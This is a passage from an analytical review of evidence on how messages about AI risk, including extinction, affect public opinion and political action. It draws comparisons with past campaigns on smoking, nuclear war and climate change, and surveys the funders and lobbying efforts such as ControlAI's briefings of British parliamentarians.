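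The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on views of immediate harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but this difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, there was a small change in the other direction that could have been chance.

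There is no consistent sign that readers replaced one worry with the other, though the article's title is stronger than its mixed results justify. Participants answered questions after reading a few headlines, and the researchers do not report following up with them later. Months of news about extinction might have a different effect.

Talk of extinction could also draw institutions' attention away from present harms without making any individual less concerned about them. A legislator can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software but have time for only one hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics would still have to show that talk of extinction causes the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential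 Risk* (2025) questions one common version of their argument, in which such talk creates hype and investment that then draw attention away from those harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then made people worry about extinction.

### Does more worry mean more support for strict rules?

People who see AI as riskier want stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two invented proposals at a time, with features that varied at random. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

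Proposals that favoured safety won roughly 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those that favoured innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, but left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices.

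This experiment cannot show whether a campaign that makes people see AI as riskier will also make them want stricter rules, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals and not the respondents' beliefs about risk. Cautious people may both fear AI and like safety rules, whatever anyone tells them. The results are also discouraging for groups such as ControlAI that want an international ban. A ban would need both China and the United States, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

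### Jobs and children, or extinction?

The most cited message test in this dispute is by Trippenbach and colleagues, who surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

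Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling topics. Extinction had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

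This method, called MaxDiff, is good at ranking messages because it does not let people rate everything highly. But it cannot show how well any message works. One theme would have ranked first and another last whether all 18 messages would have prompted thousands of people to write to their representatives or none would have prompted anyone. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message and a record of what people did next.

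Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled the average for mental health well down. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's position too. Although the jobs theme scored highest, people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

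People are also poor judges of what will move them to act. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested advertisements with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, Shreedhar explains in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. On Facebook, urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better. Americans who say that a message about jobs would make them contact their representative could be just as wrong.

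Extinction also came last in later research from Britain on which AI harms make people willing to act. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, set out its plan to test different harms in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund. By March 2026 it had run a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults each read about one of several harms and then said how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures the others against it. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act.

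More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Both tests suggest replacing messages about extinction, but they differ on which messages to use instead. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental messages, and messages about jobs did less well in Britain than their results would suggest.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, but people who were ready to act may have been angrier to begin with, so the anger may not have caused the action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not always get people to sign them.

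### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages, but they did not test any of them directly.

The evidence fits poorly with the most striking explanation, which is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message. Yet Hoes and Gilardi's readers rated the danger higher after reading headlines about catastrophe, and none of the 15 relative newcomers at Harvard lowered their estimate after an evening about the end of humanity. In the Seismic results, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, even though these weapons also kill people. The news stories that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend as a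 model are about teenagers who died.

They also point to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast repeated multiplication makes something grow. A quantity that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but many people would guess much less. Someone with this bias might find it absurd that AI could improve itself to a dangerous level within a few years. The bias is well established, but it concerns the speed of change, and a person can fear extinction without expecting it soon. A fair test would be to explain compounding growth to half the audience and see whether the extinction message then worked better on that half.

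The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This is consistent with the success of messages about jobs and children, but a personal connection does not always lead to action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from an imaginary person in the future, or an AI-written letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

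A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe extinction is likely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic outcomes unlikely, and in the October 2026 ABC poll only a third of Americans rated the risk of extinction as high. If disbelief is the problem, a short message about extinction will do badly because it gives no reasons, and a longer explanation may do better. That would also fit the Harvard results, since the audience there listened to arguments for about an hour. People can understand the risk of losing their job without such a long explanation.

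### The case for talking about extinction anyway

A popular message about AI risk can still lead to the wrong law for preventing loss of control. Someone who worries about jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and someone who worries about children may want age limits on chatbots. None of these policies would stop a company from building a system it could not control. California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, for example, does not address superintelligence. One reader of Transformer objected to broader AI safety campaigns, arguing that job loss is a governance problem and not a safety problem.

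How much this matters depends on which laws would be enough. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that only an international ban on developing more powerful AI would reduce the danger to an acceptable level. If that is right, public pressure for chatbot rules would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. But if independent testing and incident reporting would help substantially, a campaign about AI's harm to children could build support for both measures, since a regulator could use similar powers against either danger. This effect is not yet well established.

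Direct warnings have also won over some legislators, including the British parliamentarians who signed a statement about extinction. *Best practices already exist*, an essay urging people to adopt known safety measures, counts 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by mid-2026. They included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Their discussing the danger doesn't show that they believe in it, and many of them may have picked up the subject from the news rather than from a campaigner.

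This conflicts with the message tests less than it seems to, because a legislator in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while a respondent in the Seismic survey saw one sentence next to three others. Campaigners could reasonably talk about extinction to officials and about jobs in advertisements. But each audience might hear what the other is being told, and Soares's objection that listeners notice when speakers hide their real worry would then apply. Neither message test examined this objection.

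The people who test messages often have a stake in the answer. Two of the four people on Trippenbach's team came from the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, and a third came from the agency Blue State. In its appeal, Social Change Lab says its main goal is to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders can use immediately, and it offers advice to at least two advocacy organisations. On the other side, Soares had long argued for talking openly about extinction before he helped measure the effect of doing so.

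None of this makes the numbers wrong. A group that wants to win has good reason to find out which messages work, but it also has reason to test only messages it would be willing to use, and to stop once it has a clear winner. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that AI safety lacks an organisation like Climate Outreach, a British group that uses audience research to give free, neutral advice to anyone who talks about climate change. Such an organisation could test the rival messages on equal terms if both sides helped to write them.

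### From a survey answer to a phone call or a vote

Even a message that reliably changes opinions may not change what people do. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems did the persuading. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

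The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the second experiment did not find a clear one either.

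Giving people facts was more effective at changing their opinions than at getting them to sign the petition. In the first experiment, models that focused on information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other approaches, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, information about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act produced more, and a mixture of all the strategies produced the most.

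Information can lead to action. The information strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Every other strategy the researchers tried also raised signing, and the mixture raised it by 23.7 points.

The conversations changed opinions most among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing most among those who already did. Most people in Britain and the United States already want caution about AI, so campaigners there may gain more by giving supporters something to do than by supplying more facts. A group that wants an international ban on superintelligence has a harder task, because it probably still has to convince people that the ban is necessary.

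These results would shrink outside a paid study. Suppose one in 100 people who saw an online advertisement spent seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot. If the effects on them were the same as in the experiments, the campaign would gain one or two extra signatures for every 1,000 people who saw the advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues say that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle.

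Campaigns can also aim to raise an issue's salience, and a single news article can do this for a short time. In the trial reported in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, 2,573 British adults each read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest. The environment was then more salient to them than to 649 people who had read nothing. This is unsurprising, since they had just read about the environment. A campaign needs the issue to stay salient after people have read other news.

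Someone could leave a talk with a much higher estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and still vote as before. To change their vote, they would have to learn that the candidates disagree about AI and care more about that disagreement than about everything else on the ballot. In the 2026 midterms, nearly twice as many American voters called the economy very important to their vote as said the same of AI.

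Getting people to call their legislators is a more realistic goal, because a campaign can do it without persuading the average person. A US House district has roughly 600,000 adults. If one in 10,000 of them called about an AI bill, the office would receive about 60 calls, and its staff would probably notice. A survey experiment with 3,000 participants could not detect an effect that small. An average shift in opinion can therefore overstate a campaign's effect on an election and still miss its effect on calls to legislators.

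## What do earlier campaigns about other risks show?

Experiments on AI messages follow people for minutes or days, but laws usually take years. The campaigns against smoking, nuclear weapons and climate change lasted long enough to show what happened to opinion, behaviour and law afterwards. Their evidence is stronger for publicity that continues for years than for any single film or report. But most of it is weaker than evidence from a good experiment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaigns.

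### Smoking

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Health charities had asked for the inquiry, and the government paid for it. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. The report probably caused only part of this rise, because the popular press had covered the research since 1953.

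Behaviour changed more slowly. Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, compared how much Americans smoked with a prediction of how much they would have smoked without the campaign. Major events such as the 1964 report cut consumption per person by 4 to 5 percent, but only briefly. Warner estimated that the cumulative effect was much larger, and that consumption in 1975 would have been 20 to 30 percent higher without the campaign.

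Most of this effect is a projected increase in smoking that did not happen. The Berkeley Media Studies Group (2004) notes that consumption fell only modestly in the decade after the report. It says that on earlier trends, smoking would eventually have levelled off at around 6,000 cigarettes per adult a year, compared with a peak of 4,200 in 1963. If the rise was about to end anyway, Warner's estimate is too high. Many states also raised cigarette taxes in these years, and Warner credits the effect to publicity "supported by other public policies", so the estimate does not measure the effect of information alone.

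About 18 months after the report, public concern helped to get a law through Congress, but the tobacco industry helped to shape it. From January 1966, every cigarette packet had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law blocked a stricter plan by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, to require warnings in advertisements too. The tobacco companies preferred the milder version.

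The largest information campaign of the period, against smoking, cost its organisers almost nothing. In 1967, after a complaint from the lawyer John Banzhaf, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values this airtime at $50 million a year from 1968 to 1970. Cigarette consumption per person fell while the messages ran.

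Congress then banned cigarette commercials from television and radio from January 1971. The ban also ended the stations' duty to broadcast anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a few years. Several researchers have therefore asked whether the ban did less for public health than those messages had. The timing supports that possibility, but the three years of falling sales before the ban could have other causes, including the taxes.

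### A television film about nuclear war

Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* among the films that have mobilised the public. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people. The film follows people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack and the radiation sickness afterwards.

ABC paid for the film as a commercial programme and called it apolitical, but campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze used it in their campaign. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how they obtained early copies, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Few campaigns about any risk have reached such a large audience while spending so little.

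The television film *The Day After* changed few minds about policy. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same. Unexpectedly, the film helped President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. The researchers looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new movement. The film had little room to raise support for a freeze, since some polls in 1982 had already put support at 80 percent.

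Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also asked about feelings and intentions, and found much larger changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would act to help prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer expected or wanted to survive a nuclear war.

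Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that its publicity affected these people too. That may be right, but the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany the same week, and the survey had no group that had missed the news.

The two studies measured different things, and neither shows a lasting effect. Powell, in a master's thesis, reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling when *The Day After* came out. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". The group had campaigned around the broadcast, and the surveys show at most that the film made the issue more salient.

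Reagan saw the film before the public did, and it "left me greatly depressed", he wrote in a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss. He concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. According to Overpeck, he sped up research on missile defence and kept deploying missiles in Europe. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that removed those missiles. The film may have made him keener to sign, but the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, and the two sides had been negotiating for years. The film strongly affected about as powerful an official as a campaigner could hope to reach, but he still drew his own conclusion about what to do.

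### Foundations and nuclear winter

Foundations also paid that autumn to publicise the danger of nuclear winter. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and freeze much of the world. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, writes that an official of the Rockefeller Family Fund brought together about two dozen foundations and more than 100 scientists for the campaign, and that they paid a public relations firm an $80,000 retainer. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) puts the cost of the whole campaign at $100,000.

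Seitz and Reason were both hostile to the theory, so their accounts of the motives deserve some caution. The $100,000 figure is more reliable because it came from the chairman of the public relations firm. The order of events is not in dispute. Sagan announced the findings on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers and reached more than 10 million Americans. A conference in Washington followed within days, but the journal Science did not publish the research until 23 December.

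Sagan also urged the two superpowers to cut their arsenals from about 17,000 warheads to fewer than 1,000, as Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported. This tied a radical policy to the results of a very simple climate model, which had no oceans or winds and had smoke spreading instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

Some people who shared Sagan's politics also criticized the campaign. George Rathjens, who chaired an arms control group, called it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. In 1986 two climate scientists wrote that the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter was very unlikely, and by 1990 Sagan's group acknowledged that it had overestimated how severe the cooling would be.

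The warning had some scientific basis, however. The National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study from August 1983 by scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. They stressed the uncertainties but broadly agreed with Sagan's group, and thought the interiors of continents might cool by up to 30°C. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) says that far better models now predict years of frozen summers after a full-scale war, which would kill perhaps half of humanity.

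Scientists still disagree about how smaller nuclear wars would affect the climate, so a legislator who waited for expert agreement before acting would not have acted yet. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) compares two studies of the same imagined war between India and Pakistan. Both used the same climate model, but one found cooling of up to 1.6°C and the other found no nuclear winter. They differed over how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere.

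American officials responded mainly with more research. In 1985 the US military's detailed attack plans still took no account of smoke, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A year later *Nuclear Winter*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called the theory plausible but uncertain, and noted that the administration had set up a research programme across several agencies.

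Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the work of other historians, writes that Congress was largely unresponsive. One of those historians argues that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to promote deterrence and missile defence. Reason magazine similarly argued in 1985 that if burning cities were the danger, the country needed newer weapons aimed at military targets, more shelters and missile defences. Sagan's opponents could therefore accept much of the science and still reject disarmament.

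Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, thinks historians have underrated the theory's influence on the American debate. The theory may have mattered more in Moscow. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. This is weak evidence, because it was a friendly remark at a summit and the Soviet Union also needed to cut military spending. But if Gorbachev meant it, the campaign had its greatest effect on a government that the campaign's funders could not lobby or vote out.

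### Climate change

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a documentary based on Al Gore's lectures on global warming, is another of the successes that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. The billionaire Jeff Skoll, who wanted films to promote social causes, backed it through a production company he had founded. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people who had seen the film knew more about the causes of warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions, though their willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

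The economist Grant Jacobsen measured behaviour directly, using purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose about 50 percent more in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it than in areas further away. Purchases in the two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times, so this is fairly good evidence that the film caused the increase. But very few people bought offsets at all, and there was little sign that the new buyers bought them again a year later.

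Nationwide, concern about global warming rose and fell. Gallup found that 63 percent of Americans worried about it at least a fair amount in 1989, the year after a NASA scientist's warning to the Senate made the front pages. The figure was 66 percent in 2008 and 51 percent in 2011. By then a recession had begun and the parties had moved further apart on the issue, so the fall doesn't show that people had forgotten what they learned from the film.

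American law lagged far behind this concern. President Clinton took office in 1993 hoping for a major climate treaty, but international and domestic setbacks defeated him, according to the National Security Archive's *Energy and the Environment*. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The House passed a limit on emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did not pass a large climate law until 2022. That law relied on subsidies, many of which Congress cut back in 2025.

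Britain's Parliament passed a law in 2008 requiring the government to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and only a handful of members voted against it. The British public had heard much the same warnings as the American public. But Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had spent three years campaigning for a specific bill, and more than 400 members of Parliament had signed a motion supporting one. The main parties were also competing to look green. This fits Kingdon's account of how issues reach the agenda and suggests that signatures like those ControlAI has collected have more effect when they support a bill that is ready to pass.

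### Paying for doubt

In all three cases somebody organised a reply to the warnings. The tobacco companies began in January 1954, ten years before the Surgeon General's report, by publishing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It cast doubt on the research and promised to fund more of it. The companies only needed to keep the safety of cigarettes in question, which gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and legislators a reason to put off voting. "Doubt is our product," an executive at one company wrote in 1969.

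The tobacco industry also tried to use broadcasting's fairness rules to get airtime. After cigarette commercials went off the air, the FCC decided that the danger of smoking was no longer a controversial issue, so stations that broadcast health warnings did not have to give tobacco companies time to respond. In *Larus & Brother Co., Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1971), a tobacco company and others complained to the Fourth Circuit that the FCC had given no objective standard for when a controversy ends, but the court sided with the FCC. The complaint had some merit, because a regulator that declares a debate over too early could silence critics who turn out to be right.

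Supporters of Reagan's missile defence plan founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, after Sagan's warnings of nuclear winter had made the plan look pointless. Smithsonian magazine reports that the institute pressed news organisations to "balance" critical stories with favourable ones, and later did the same on climate change. One of its founders had run a research programme for a tobacco company. Historians such as Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway therefore treat the campaigns about tobacco, nuclear winter and climate as parts of one struggle.

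Counter-campaigns can also affect what scientists are willing to say. According to Smithsonian magazine, the climate scientist Michael Mann has written that attacks on his colleagues have often led them to emphasise the best case. The physicist Freeman Dyson felt the opposite pressure during the nuclear winter dispute. He thought the research was dreadful but hesitated to say so in public, because nobody wanted to seem in favour of nuclear war. In either case, officials who rely on experts' public statements may get a distorted picture.

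Nobody has measured how many years these counter-campaigns added to the delay. Smokers were addicted and drivers needed petrol, so lawmakers would have met resistance even if nobody had paid to spread doubt. Still, funders who budget only for spreading their own message should expect opponents to spend money too. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several super PACs already exist to help elect legislators inclined to avoid AI regulation.

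### How far AI resembles these cases

Smoking is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it is the least like AI in that a smoker who believed the Surgeon General could quit without waiting for Congress. Individuals can't protect themselves from nuclear war or a loss of control over AI in that way, so information about these dangers reduces them only if it changes what governments or companies do. Some AI harms are closer to smoking. For example, a parent who learns that chatbots have encouraged teenagers to harm themselves can take the app off a child's phone.

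The evidence about smoking was also much stronger. The 1964 committee drew on studies that had followed more than a million men, and reported that cigarette smokers died at a rate about 70 percent higher than non-smokers. For extinction risk there are no deaths to count, and people who study it disagree widely about the odds. AI is more like nuclear winter in this way, where scientists had to rely on models because, as Sagan put it, the experiment "can be performed once, at most". AI campaigners who build their case on one alarming estimate may have the same trouble Sagan had when the estimate changes. An argument that still holds at a much lower probability would be safer.

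Nuclear war was also easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe, because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. Yet even a vivid film about nuclear war left most views on arms policy unchanged, so making an AI catastrophe easier to picture may not be enough to change views on AI policy.

AI is changing much faster than cigarettes did. In the seven years between the Surgeon General's report and the end of cigarette commercials, the product stayed largely the same, so the early studies remained relevant. ChatGPT had been available for only four years by late 2026. A campaign that takes a decade to build up its effect, as the one against smoking did, could produce a rule for systems that nobody uses any more. But fast change may help campaigners, because each new system gives journalists a reason to return to the subject.

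AI is unusual in that some of the warnings come from the companies that sell it. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, while the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Campaigners therefore don't face an industry united in denying the danger. But some people will suspect that the companies' warnings are meant to advertise how powerful their products are.

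A company can also admit the danger and still fight a particular rule. The mild labelling law that cigarette makers preferred in 1965 stopped states from requiring stronger labels. A weak federal AI law that overrides stricter state laws would give AI companies a similar advantage.

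## What have foundations and donors paid for, and what came of it?

Donors who want governments to take AI risk seriously have paid for specialists to work in legislators' offices, courses for political staff, journalism, videos and meetings with politicians. Few have published results beyond the number of people they trained or reached. The best-documented effort is ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament, which won the public support of 125 parliamentarians in under two years. The campaign probably got Parliament to talk more about superintelligence, but nobody knows how many of those parliamentarians would have spoken up anyway, and the government has rejected the ban ControlAI wants.

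### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in assets, according to Observer, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2026 it made its largest grant for technical safety research, promising up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. The research may eventually give officials better safety measures to require of companies, but the grant doesn't fund efforts to inform those officials.

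The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, focuses more on politicians and the public. It received a very large cryptocurrency donation from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that signers of the 2025 letter included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Pro-Human AI Coalition likewise tries to unite groups that disagree about most other things.

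Other foundations care more about harms that have already begun. In 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to help launch a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and jobs. In April the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $10 million in exploratory grants to at least 13 organisations for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The major grants went to a Stanford project on technological surprises and a Vanderbilt University project on defences against deepfakes and similar deception.

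Adding these sums together wouldn't show how much was spent on informing people about AI risk, because they also cover laboratory research, education and other technologies. The funders also mean different things by "AI risk". A legislator may hear about weak defences in the power grid from Hewlett's grantees, while ControlAI would tell her about extinction, so the two programmes, if successful, might lead her to support quite different laws.

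### Fellowships and courses

A fellowship pays a specialist to work inside government for a limited time. TechCongress has placed technologists in the offices of members of Congress since 2016. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first group in 2022. Stanford HAI instead holds a boot camp for congressional staff every year.

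The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Transformer reports that it also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs the think tank's AI policy work, says congressional staff often come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has told them nothing more. Because those staff already want information, they should be easier to help than officials who delete unsolicited emails.

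In its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation told supporters that dozens of people had gone through its talent programmes that year and that its scholars had helped shape federal law, executive orders and state legislation. That may be true, but many other groups were pressing the same officials, and a list of laws the scholars worked on doesn't show which would have turned out differently without them.

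Fellowships are hard to evaluate because an office that asks for an AI specialist probably already plans to work on AI. If it introduces three AI bills the next year, the fellow may have improved the bills without prompting them. A fellow might also help a legislator who opposes regulation write a better speech against it, so a fellowship can succeed without increasing support for regulation.

There are still reasons to expect fellowships to work better than outside briefings. In the experiments on veterans' bills, legislators seemed to respond to an aide inside the legislature but not to an outside campaigner. A fellow is also there while a bill is being drafted, and can answer questions that nobody thought to ask in a 45-minute meeting. Critics object that many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank,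 thinks the fellowships do good on balance, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire experts itself.

### Journalism, films, books and video

Donors also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. Its funders have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. In April 2026 Hoffman's philanthropy gave $9 million to the newsroom CalMatters to expand a tool that tracks legislators' votes and campaign donations. The tool covers every subject, but voters who care about AI need that kind of information to reward or punish legislators for their records.

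The Future of Life Institute backed *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of small killer drones. Campaigners showed it at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and it reached a very large audience online, but the talks were still going on years later. In 2025, Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction risk that became a bestseller. Its sales show that people were interested, but those who bought a book with that title may already have been worried.

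ControlAI also worked with content creators on 14 videos, and those creators had more than 20 million subscribers combined, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The number of people who watched and understood the message could be much smaller, because a subscriber may never see a particular video and some people subscribe to several channels. More than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to legislators in Britain and the United States. That is better evidence of action than the subscriber figure, though it averages about five messages a person, and there is no count of how many of them would have written anyway.

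### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. Of the total, 42 percent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords and 22 percent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She got these meetings mostly by sending unsolicited messages and following up persistently.

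*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that before the briefings, 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer said it was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building a dangerous system, its board would stop it.

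García Martínez begins with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it, because a stranger from a campaign group has little authority of her own. Then she explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and that even they don't fully understand the result. She keeps the arguments simple enough for a parliamentarian to repeat to constituents and colleagues. This seems sensible, but some parliamentarians who sign may be relying more on the famous names than on the argument.

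She ends by asking for support for a statement of three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and AI company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which it describes as a threat to national and global security. The third is a request for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

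A cautious politician could sign the statement without believing that AI may kill everyone, since the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The statement also doesn't mention a ban, so signing it didn't commit ControlAI's 125 supporters to prohibiting superintelligence. García Martínez says ControlAI moved on to that proposal as parliamentarians came to understand the problem.

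About one in three of the legislators she had briefed by May 2025 agreed to support the campaign. By early 2026 the share was about one in two, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the push.

### Why a list of names might matter

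ControlAI wants AI risk to become common knowledge, which requires legislators to know what their colleagues think. A public list of supporters shows them this, but a private letter to each legislator would not.

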